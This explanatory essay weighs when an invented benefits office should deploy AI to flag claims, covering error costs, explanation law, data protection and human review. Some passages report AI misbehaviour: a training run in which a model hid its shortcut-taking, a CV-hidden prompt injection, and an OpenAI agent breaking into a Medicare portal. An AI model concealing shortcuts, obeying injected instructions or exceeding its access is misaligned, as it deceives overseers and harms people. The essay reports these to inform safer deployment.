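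Now suppose the office suspends payment on every flagged claim, and that this does an average of £600 of harm to each person whose claim is sound, through borrowing, late rent and the effort of getting the money back. The false flags then do about £3.5 million of harm, and the system is roughly £1.8 million worse than doing nothing. Suspension would be worse than doing nothing whenever the average harm exceeded about £301. Stopping payments sooner might save more on each irregular claim, but it would have to save another £916 on each to break even. A calculation that counted only the office's own money would leave out this harm, because the claimants bear it.

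Putting a price on a missed rent payment is as much a moral judgement as an estimate, and some people would refuse to weigh one against savings at all. The arithmetic is still useful to them because it shows how many people the office proposes to harm for each irregular claim it catches. That number is about three if 2% of claims are irregular, and about six if 1% are.

### Better prediction or more capacity

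Where an organisation uses predictions to offer help, researchers have a formal way to compare a better model with more staff. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider an agency that wants to find the people in greatest need but can screen only some of the population. Let α be the share of people it can screen, and let *R*² measure the quality of its predictions, from 0 if they explain none of the variation in outcomes to 1 if they explain all of it. The value *V* is the share of the neediest people whom the agency screens. The prediction-access ratio (PAR) compares the gain from a small increase in capacity with the gain from a small improvement in prediction:

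PAR = [*V*(α + Δ, *R*²) − *V*(α, *R*²)] / [*V*(α, *R*² + Δ) − *V*(α, *R*²)].

Suppose that screening one more percentage point of the population would find an extra 2% of the neediest people, while raising *R*² by one percentage point would find an extra 1%. The PAR is 2, so the agency should expand capacity unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the prediction.

The researchers tested this on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on the earlier spells to predict how long each would last, and tested it on spells from 2015. About 15% lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. The model's *R*² was only 0.15, which is typical for predictions of social outcomes. An office that used it to screen a quarter of jobseekers would reach 56% of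 those who would become long-term unemployed. To reach three quarters of them, it would need to screen about 40% of all jobseekers.

With a model of that quality, adding capacity generally helped more than an equal numerical improvement in *R*², especially when the office could screen few people. The researchers' mathematical model, which assumes that outcomes and errors follow bell curves, gives a similar result over the range where they think most such programmes operate. Improving prediction helps most at the extremes. An agency choosing almost at random gains a lot from a basic model, and one with nearly perfect predictions and just enough capacity gains from perfecting them.

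The researchers also tried a decision tree with four levels of questions, small enough to print on one sheet of paper. With it, the share of high-risk jobseekers found fell by 1% to 8%, a gap the office could close by screening more people.

These results assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job advice, and roughly right for a benefits office that sends a polite letter. It is false when the office suspends payments, because expanding capacity would then cut off more people with valid claims.

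The answer also depends on what an agency values. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated a cash-transfer programme using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. When the goal was to get money to as many poor households as possible, a programme starting from typical levels did best by expanding its surveys and payments together. When reaching the very poorest mattered more, it did best by spending much of its initial budget on surveys to target the money better. In their German case, a simple rule based on people's past dealings with the employment agency captured nearly all the useful information.

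An organisation may not need to make predictions about individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a simple mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues, in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. Real programmes vary, and Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues cite a study of eviction prevention in which targeting individuals did substantially better than targeting neighbourhoods.

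### Statistical rules and expert judgement

The present process is not a safe default either, because experts have a poor record against statistical rules. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job, scored each as 0 or 1, and added them up. He compared his totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men.

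| | Right when predicting success on parole | Right when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's rule | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule made a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected more such studies in a 1954 book and found that statistical rules were seldom worse than clinicians and often much better. Later reviews had similar results. Grove and colleagues (2000) examined 136 predictions and found that mechanical rules were clearly more accurate than clinicians in 46%, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that statistical methods were more accurate in 52% of 48 predictions and clinicians in 10%.

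Recht argues that the method of evaluation largely determines this result. Meehl gave the expert and the rule the same data, allowed only a few possible outcomes, and judged both by their average score. Suppose 100 claims look identical on paper and 30 of them are irregular. Someone who sees only the paper has no basis for telling them apart, so must give all 100 the same probability. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is irregular and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. Predicting 0.3 for every claim scores 0.21, predicting 0.5 scores 0.25, and predicting 0 scores 0.30. No single number does better than 0.3, the actual rate. Under this kind of scoring, the best prediction can always be calculated from the rate in each group, and statistical rules calculate those rates. Recht calls this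 "metrical determinism", because the choice of metric determines the best procedure.

The argument is right about the ideal rule, but a real rule has to estimate its rates from past cases, and it can fail if it has too few cases or if people's behaviour changes. The studies are therefore still informative, because they found that crude rules like Burgess's often did as well as trained experts.

An expert may know something that the data leave out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician could spot this, but wanted someone to count how often clinicians were right when they made such exceptions. An office can record each time an officer overrules the flag and check later which was correct. Discretion also serves purposes that this count would miss. Recht points out that doctors and judges often consider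 benefits that no score includes, and that the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. Heavy reliance on rules can also erode the expertise that staff need to notice exceptions.

For an organisation choosing a system, this record supports simple rules at least as much as complex ones. Burgess's method needed a pencil.

### From a good prediction to a good decision

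A system can predict better than both the staff and the simple rule without improving anyone's life. Liu and colleagues explain why by comparing two decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because they already know what an umbrella does and carrying it doesn't change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how much better the patient would do with it than without it, and a prediction of how ill the patient will become doesn't provide that information.

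In many public programmes, predicting who is most at risk doesn't identify who would benefit most from help. One programme in the United States scored people on unemployment insurance by how long they were likely to claim, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Black and colleagues (2003) improved the predictions, but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Even a perfect forecast would not have directed the services to the people they helped most. An agency might still choose to help the worst-off first, but it should defend that as a choice about fairness instead of assuming that it also produces the greatest benefit.

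Predictions also have no effect if nobody acts on them. In a 30-month trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, researchers randomly determined whether judges saw a risk score when setting bail conditions. Seeing the score made a negligible difference to the judges' decisions overall, and few notable differences to what defendants went on to do. In an earlier trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended employment programmes. A data-driven advising scheme did raise the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. But the scheme combined data with advice to students, so the trial can't show how much the predictions contributed.

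Trials like these test the whole procedure, which is what the organisation is choosing. The benefits office could randomly assign claims to the present process, the simple rule or the AI system, and send a letter after every flag. It would then compare the irregular payments stopped, the staff hours used, and how long people with sound claims waited for their money. DWP already measures one such effect. When staff approve an advance that the model rated high-risk, the median payment arrives one day later than for advances approved automatically. A median can hide a few very long waits, so the office would also need to report the worst cases.

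## When is a decision too poorly explained to automate?

Even if a trial showed that an AI system did better than both the staff and a simple rule, a claimant whose payment stopped would still need to know why. Without a reason, the claimant can't tell whether the office has made a mistake or what evidence would correct it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned the UK government that harm is more likely because AI systems are opaque and because people often don't know when an organisation is using AI in a way that affects them.

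### Three kinds of explanation

The word "explanation" is used for at least three things. Suppose the invented benefits office flags a claim by a woman called Ana. A clerk mistyped her rent, so the office's records show it rising from £600 to £900 a month. Her bank still has her old address. The office could explain any of the following.

- How the system works in general: it compares each claim with past claims that turned out to be irregular, and flags the 6.5% that look most like them.
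- Why this case came out as it did: the system flagged Ana's claim because of the recorded rise in rent and the mismatched address.
- What she could change or contest: if her rent is still £600, she can send her tenancy agreement, and an officer will correct the record and look at the claim again.

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* points out that people can use an explanation to challenge a decision if they think the reasoning is flawed, or to change their behaviour and get a better result next time if they think it is sound. A borrower may want to change their behaviour, but Ana has done nothing wrong and needs to contest the record.

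The ICO advises organisations to match the level of detail to the audience. Ana needs the reasons in her case and a way to dispute them. An officer reviewing the flag needs those reasons, the records behind them, and enough general understanding of the system to know when to doubt it. A court needs all three kinds of explanation and evidence that they are true, because it may have to decide whether the office's method was lawful and whether it was applied properly to Ana.

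The ICO also separates explanations of outcomes from explanations of process, which cover how the organisation designed and governed the system. If an office writes to tell Ana that it tested its software for bias, it is explaining its process. That may reassure her, but it won't help her show that her rent is £600.

Fraud investigators have a reason to withhold some details. If the system flagged rent rises of more than a third, a dishonest claimant who knew this could report a rise of 30%. But this is a better argument for keeping thresholds secret than for hiding the facts in Ana's own file, which she needs to see to correct any errors.

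### The EU right to an explanation

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and said trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the score and other information it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

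An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to, although the company had disclosed nothing more. The customer went back to court, and the dispute reached the EU court.

The EU court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data it had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

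The word "actually" matters because the company's account did not seem to match the refusal. If the real profile differed from the one it had described to her, the company would have to explain the difference, and a plausible description of how such scores usually work would not be enough.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to hand over much more, including the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. Most customers could do little with that material, but a court could use it to check whether the simple explanation was true. Under the EU court's ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever disclosure would compromise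 a trade secret.

The ruling covers solely automated decisions, which can include a score that a lender relies on heavily. People ask for an explanation after a decision, so the ruling doesn't require an organisation to prove anything before launch. The benefits office could make explanation a condition of launch by running the system on a random sample of past claims and writing an explanation for each flag. It would launch only if the explanations named the personal data used and matched the real calculation, and if the supplier promised in writing to show a court or regulator whatever the explanations left out. If the supplier refused, the office would end the project, however accurate the software was.

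### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a computer made it. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on the regulation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and to include every principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

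The duty is narrower than the European one because a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

The commentary also lets lenders choose the principal reasons in more than one way. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example the pass mark is 60.

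| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 25 | 38 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 37 | 61 | 77 |

If a lender gave a refused applicant two reasons, it would name residence and debts when comparing her with people who barely passed, but payment history and residence when comparing her with everyone. Both answers are accurate, but she can't learn from either what it would take to get the loan. Even if she matched the people who barely passed on residence and debts, she would score 56, and the lender would still refuse her.

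The CFPB applied the duty to complex models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), telling lenders that they could not defend themselves by claiming that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the use of its sample refusal forms and dozens of unrelated documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB wrote that it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

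The withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, an American consumer group, says in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents. This slightly overstates the case, because the bureau complained that many of them went beyond the law, but it did not single out the guidance on complex models. The commentary still requires accurate reasons, so a lender whose model can't supply them would still break the rules, though the CFPB has become less likely to pursue it. State authorities and other federal regulators share some of the CFPB's powers.

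Regulation B is changing, so lenders should check the current text. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations sued in October 2026 over the CFPB's removal or narrowing of three protections in the regulation. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. An accurate reason for denying credit can therefore still be unfair if it relies on such a proxy. The article also reports that another regulator is giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

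As a condition for launch, the American duty to explain credit refusals would bar a lender from using a credit model until it could trace each refusal to factors the model actually scored. An organisation that wants people to be able to contest its decisions should require more, because a reason such as "length of residence" gives an applicant very little to argue with.

### Readable models and explanations fitted afterwards

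This tracing is easiest with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from the data to the result, such as the lender's scorecard or a small decision tree. The calculation is itself the explanation, so the two can't differ. But someone still has to choose which parts of the calculation to mention, as with the scorecard. A scorecard with 300 factors would also be too long for anyone to follow, even if each step was simple.

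Many machine-learning models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow. Developers often produce an explanation for such a model afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. One method is to train a simple model to imitate the complex one. Another is to alter the facts of a case and record how the output changes.

An imitation can agree with a system on most cases without explaining why the system flags people. Suppose a supplier reports that its simple version agrees with the benefits office's system on 93.5% of claims. The system leaves 93.5% of claims alone, so an imitation that never flagged anyone would agree just as often and explain none of the 7,800 flags. The office should ask how often the two agree about flagged claims.

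Scores for how much each fact contributed to a decision can mislead even when the arithmetic is exact. A common method uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. It adds the facts in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Two hypothetical versions of the system that flagged Ana illustrate the problem.

- The strict version flags a claim only if it finds both a large rise in rent and a mismatched address.
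- The broad version flags a claim if it finds either.

The flag is triggered by whichever fact comes last in the strict version and whichever comes first in the broad version, so each fact gets half the credit in both. The office would therefore give Ana the same explanation under either version, that her rent and address contributed equally. But she can clear the flag by correcting only the rent if the office uses the strict version, whereas she has to correct the address as well if it uses the broad one.

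Tools that alter facts can also create impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of earnings. The model's output on such a case may be a poor guide to how it treats real people. A developer who wanted to hide a model's use of a factor could train it to ignore that factor in artificial cases. The ICO asks organisations to consider whether their added tools give meaningful and accurate information, and whether the model is interpretable enough given its effect on people.

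The office can give Ana a more dependable answer by rerunning the real system with her correct rent. This tests the system itself rather than an imitation of it. The answer is still partial, because many different changes might remove the flag, and the office chooses which to try.

### Written reasons from language models

A large language model, which produces text based on patterns in a huge body of writing, can give a fluent reason for almost any decision. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reports what led to the answer. It may not be faithful, because the model generates it like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it includes everything that affected the answer.

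Training can make the problem worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to earn a high mark without doing the task properly, to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

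In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small, was not part of any model that Google released, and did not involve decisions about people, so a benefits office can't use its percentages to estimate how often its own system will leave things out. But if the office penalised a model for mentioning nationality, the mentions might disappear while nationality still affected the flags.

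A buyer may also not know how much control a model has over its own written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist. A high score makes a model's written reasoning weaker evidence of how it reached a decision, though it doesn't show that the model hides anything.

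An organisation can check whether a model's explanations leave out factors that affected its decisions, without looking inside the model. Staff can submit the same file twice, changing one fact that should not matter, such as the claimant's name. Suppose they do this with 500 files, the decision changes in 30, and the explanation mentions the name in only 6 of those. The other 24 explanations may have left out the name's influence. Staff also need to resubmit files unchanged, because a language model's answers can vary by chance. The check can only detect influences that staff thought to test.

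### Human reasons and lost accuracy

Caseworkers can't fully explain their decisions either. An officer may sincerely believe that the dates on a form made them suspicious, when it was actually the claimant's manner. Banning every decision with a hidden cause would rule out most human decisions.

The American credit rules sensibly require that, when a person makes the decision, the reasons relate to the parts of the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. They don't require the person to describe their thought process. A stated reason is useful partly because it commits the officer who gives it. A supervisor can compare it with the file, ask further questions, and expect the officer to treat similar claims the same way.

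An office could judge an AI system's reasons in the same way, by whether they justify the decision, regardless of what produced them. If Ana's records did show an undeclared second income, stopping her payment might be right even if the system had picked her out for some other reason. But good reasons in each case can hide selective treatment. If a system looked for undeclared income only among people with foreign names, it could give a valid reason every time, and the office would never check anyone else.

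Only a comparison across many claims would reveal this. The comparison is easier with software, because an office can run a system on thousands of altered files, which it could never do with an officer. But a hidden pattern in the system's decisions would affect all 120,000 claims rather than one officer's caseload. It seems fair to require reasons for decisions by either, and to test the system much harder.

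Insisting on a readable model may also reduce accuracy, though sometimes only slightly, as with the one-page decision tree for German jobseekers. In the invented office, the simple rule wrongly flags 6,100 people a year and the AI system 5,880. Suppose 30% of the people the AI system wrongly flags clear themselves before they lose any money, which leaves 4,116 who don't. The simple rule would leave about as many if its clearer reasons raised that share to about 33%. It would still miss 220 irregular claims that the AI system finds, and the office would have to decide whether better explanations justified missing them.

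The choice is harder when no readable model is nearly as accurate, as may be true of medical scans. A patient whose scan reaches a specialist sooner probably cares more about whether the tool is right than about how it works, and the specialist will soon find out whether it was right. An unexplained output is easier to accept when someone independently checks it before it does harm. Nobody can check a loan refusal this way, because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

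### A test for one refused claim

Before launch, staff can take one claim that the system would refuse or suspend and put it through five steps.

1. Someone who did not build the system writes the claimant a letter in plain words, giving the data used, the main reasons, and the evidence that would change the result.
2. A person who knows nothing about the system reads the letter and lists what they would send to contest the decision. If they can't, the letter fails.
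3. Staff correct the disputed facts in a copy of the file and run the system again. The result should change if the letter implied that it would.
4. Staff change facts that the letter does not mention, such as name, nationality or postcode. The result should stay the same.
5. An officer decides, from the letter and the file, whether the reasons justify the refusal under the benefit rules. "The score was high" is not a reason.

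One passing letter is little evidence that the rest would pass. If the letters for 59 randomly chosen claims all pass, the office can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its letters would fail. A 5% failure rate would still affect 390 of the 7,800 people flagged each year, so the office should decide before the test how many failures it will accept.

Suppose the letter to Ana mentions only her rent. At the third step, staff change the rent to £600, but the broad version of the system still flags her because of the address. The letter has failed because it omits the address, but staff can probably fix that, so the office should delay the launch until its letters list every fact that is enough to trigger a flag. If staff can't find any set of reasons that reliably predicts what the system will do, the office should reject automatic suspension. It could still send the flags to an officer,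 who would have to find a reason in the file before stopping anyone's money.

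## When is the data too poorly protected to go ahead?

To flag Ana's claim, the benefits office has to hold details of her rent, her address and some of her bank records, and let a system read them. Ana would get no benefit if she withheld these details. A leak is also harder to put right than a wrong suspension. The office can repay money, but it can't undo the harm if a violent former partner learns where Ana has moved.

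### From the claim form to the flag

Ana fills in a form and uploads her tenancy agreement. The office needs a legal basis for using those details to look for fraud. It sends her file to the supplier that runs the software, and the office, the supplier or both store it. The software reads the file, perhaps alongside other people's, and produces a flag with a short written summary.

Protection can fail at any of these steps. If it does, the office should stop the deployment unless it can remove the danger. If using less data or letting the system do less would remove it, the office only needs to narrow the scope.

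| Step | Stop the deployment if | Narrow its scope if |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The office can't trace where important records came from. | The records include details the decision doesn't need, such as clinic payments on a bank statement. |
| Legal basis | No valid ground lets the office use the data for this decision. | The ground covers checking claims but not suspending payments. |
| Transfer to a supplier | The supplier uses the data for its own purposes or won't disclose what it keeps. | One optional feature passes data to another company, and the office can switch it off. |
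| Storage | The office can't control who reads the files, or can't delete them. | The office keeps files for longer than it needs them. |
| The model's access | An outsider could steer the system into other people's files or payments, and the office can't take those powers away. | The system can open more files than its task requires. |
| Output | The results reveal one claimant's details to another, and the office can't prevent it. | The summary repeats sensitive details that the officer doesn't need. |

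The office could encrypt every file and still have no legal basis for using the data. A public office usually relies on its official duties as that basis instead of consent, since Ana can hardly refuse. But a legal basis for calculating her benefit doesn't automatically cover using her tenancy agreement to train fraud software.

Organisations usually use a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to decide whether personal data is protected well enough to go ahead. The law requires one where the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as *Data Protection Impact Assessment Copilot Chat* explains. Suppliers sometimes provide a template, such as Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) for public bodies. Microsoft's template leaves customers responsible for meeting the legal requirements, so an office can't rely on it as proof that its own use is lawful.

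Storage is often the easiest step to improve. If the office kept every file for six years, a thief could reach 720,000 claims. Deleting the supplier's copies after 30 days would limit a thief who broke into the supplier to about 10,000.

### What a supplier keeps

Dutch public bodies advised against using Microsoft 365 Copilot because of how Microsoft handled data, and later accepted it for limited use. Copilot uses a language model to search, summarise and draft documents. In December 2024, SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, published an assessment of Copilot that identified four high risks. Privacy-Web's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisicos* reports that it was unclear which personal data Microsoft collected and stored about people's use of the tool. People who asked to see their data got incomplete and incomprehensible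 answers. SURF advised institutions not to use Copilot for the time being.

The Dutch government and Microsoft had agreed that Microsoft would be a processor, handling personal data only on its customer's instructions. According to Privacy-Web's *Privacy risicos voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart*, an assessment found that Microsoft also processed data outside those instructions. The government's supplier-management office and the municipalities' information security service advised against using Copilot until Microsoft had reduced four high risks. One was that people could suffer economic or social harm if someone relied on generated text that contained factual errors about them. Ana would face this risk if an assistant summarised her claim.

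Microsoft then made changes. After extensive negotiations, SURF lowered two of the four high risks to medium in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), by Privacy Company, which carried out the new assessment, counted two medium risks and nine low ones and still did not give full approval. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser reported on Microsoft's behalf in May 2026 that a further review had left the advice unchanged and that responsible use remained possible.

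The original advice was an effective delay because it listed specific defects and the assessors went back to check them. But a single benefits office would probably have got less, because SURF and the government were negotiating for a large group of customers. The findings are also about Copilot as a general office assistant, so they don't justify using it to decide claims.

An approval can also go out of date. Jose Lugo's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that in January 2026 the AI company Anthropic began processing some Copilot data for Microsoft. That data falls outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. An office that had approved the transfer in 2025 would need to reassess it.

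### What language models add

A language model can produce personal information that nobody collected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists seven states that information passes through: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. It argues that traditional data governance covers only the first. If a model reads Ana's bank statement and infers from pharmacy payments that she is ill, the office holds sensitive information that it never asked for and may have no right to use. Deleting the statement won't delete an inference that the system has stored elsewhere.

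Sensitive details can also leak through the output. An assistant that can search every claim may put a neighbour's details into a letter to Ana. The office can prevent this by giving the assistant only Ana's file. A model trained on claims may also reproduce fragments of them. This is harder to rule out, which is a good reason not to train a model on claimants' files unless the task requires it.

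A model that reads text written by strangers is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into the text and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

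The title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form ends up as a command to a database. Developers can fix that flaw completely by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text it receives, whether from the recruiter or the candidate. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Developers can mark outside text as data or train models to give priority to the developers' instructions, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases is even less effective, because an attacker can reword them endlessly.

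If a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, but an office that notices the failed attempts can block the attacker.

David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). The organisation has to judge how much risk it can tolerate, and can start from the worst result of a successful attack, which David C equates with giving the attacker direct control of every tool the model can use. If the model only drafts a summary for an officer who also reads the file, the worst result is a misleading summary. But a model that can open any claim and change any payment could let an attacker steal money and expose the data of 120,000 people, so the office should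 not deploy it.

The office should reject the design or change what the system can do, rather than wait for the supplier to fix prompt injection. A delay needs a test that will show the defect is gone, and there may never be one for prompt injection.

### The Medicare portal breach

An agent is software that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions. It can do harm even when no outsider has tried to misdirect it. In June 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI, the American AI company, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

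OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or login details. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The agency then overlooked the email for almost 36 hours.

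Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects of OpenAI's Medicare breach as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. It also told departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

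The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and no agency had deployed it to handle claims, so the incident doesn't show how often a product an office buys would behave this way. It is better evidence about data storage, because the agent got in through a flaw in the agency's server, without an account or password. An office faces that danger even if it uses no AI. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, recommends reducing old technology and connecting fewer systems to the internet. It also found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. An office that uses AI can guard against a similar delay by putting a reporting deadline in its supplier's contract and naming someone to receive the report.

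### "No system is perfectly secure"

No system is perfectly secure. Officers already lose laptops, accept forged documents and sometimes look up people they know. If the office demanded perfect security, it would have to shut down its present process too. It should ask how much risk the new system adds and whether the benefits justify that risk.

An AI system can still put data at greater risk than officers or ordinary software do. An officer who misuses their access might open a few hundred files before anyone notices, whereas one attack on a system with access to every claim could expose them all. The office can also usually fix an ordinary software flaw once it knows about it, but it may not be able to fix a system's vulnerability to prompt injection.

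The history of SQL injection, an older attack on databases, supports arguments both for going ahead with AI and for delaying it. Websites kept using databases through a decade of break-ins and leaks, until better defaults made the attack rare, and few people would now say that organisations should have waited. But the harm fell on the people whose data leaked, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

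### Turning a no-go into a limited go

If a supplier offers the office an agent that reads tenancy agreements, searches every claim and adjusts payments, the office could turn it down and ask for something narrower.

1. The model reads one agreement at a time, on a computer with no internet connection and no access to other claims.
2. It returns only the monthly rent and the start date. Ordinary software rejects anything that isn't an amount of money or a date.
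3. That software compares the two values with Ana's record and sends any mismatch to an officer, along with the original agreement.
4. Only the officer can change a record or a payment.

A hidden instruction could then do little more than produce a false rent figure, which a dishonest claimant could already do by forging the agreement. This design follows David C's recommendation that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Ana can't open her neighbour's claim, so a model reading Ana's upload shouldn't be able to open it either.

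Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control, the older kind of limit, which restricts what data a system may read, from "action control", which restricts what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The office needs both. Read-only access to every claim would prevent theft but still allow a leak, and access to even one claim would be dangerous if the system could redirect that claimant's payments.

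Limits on how an AI product uses data are more dependable when they don't rely on the product to enforce them. Organisations can put sensitivity labels on documents to control how Copilot handles them, but Jose Lugo cites incidents in June 2025 and January 2026 that showed the labels could fail under certain conditions. Keeping a document out of the system's reach is therefore safer than labelling it.

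An organisation can also set the scope by type of data or task. Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025) reports that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency encouraged the use of public AI tools for work with government data at the OFFICIAL level, a classification for routine information. Joint guidance on agents, issued in May 2026 by cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is stricter. PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it as advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. The supplier's original agent would clearly not comply with that advice.

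Limiting the data a system can use may make its benefits too small to justify using it. If the flagging system would find 220 more irregular claims than the simple rule with bank records, but only 100 more without them, the office should pay no more than £120,000 a year for the system without them.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. The benefits office may not need a tenancy agreement from every claimant every year. If it asked only the 15% whose rent had changed, it would collect 18,000 agreements instead of 120,000, and officers might be able to read those themselves.

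## When is human review real enough to rely on?

The office's narrower design for reading tenancy agreements is safe largely because an officer makes every change to a record or payment. Other safeguards also depend on an officer checking the flag before Ana loses any money. None of these safeguards protects her if the officer clicks "approve" without looking.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose Ana's claim reaches an officer who can suspend her payment or clear the flag. The officer needs five things to review the claim properly.

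- Time to read the file and, if necessary, to ring Ana. An officer with 40 files to finish that day can't do this.
- Information beyond the flag itself, including the tenancy agreement and Ana's own account of her rent.
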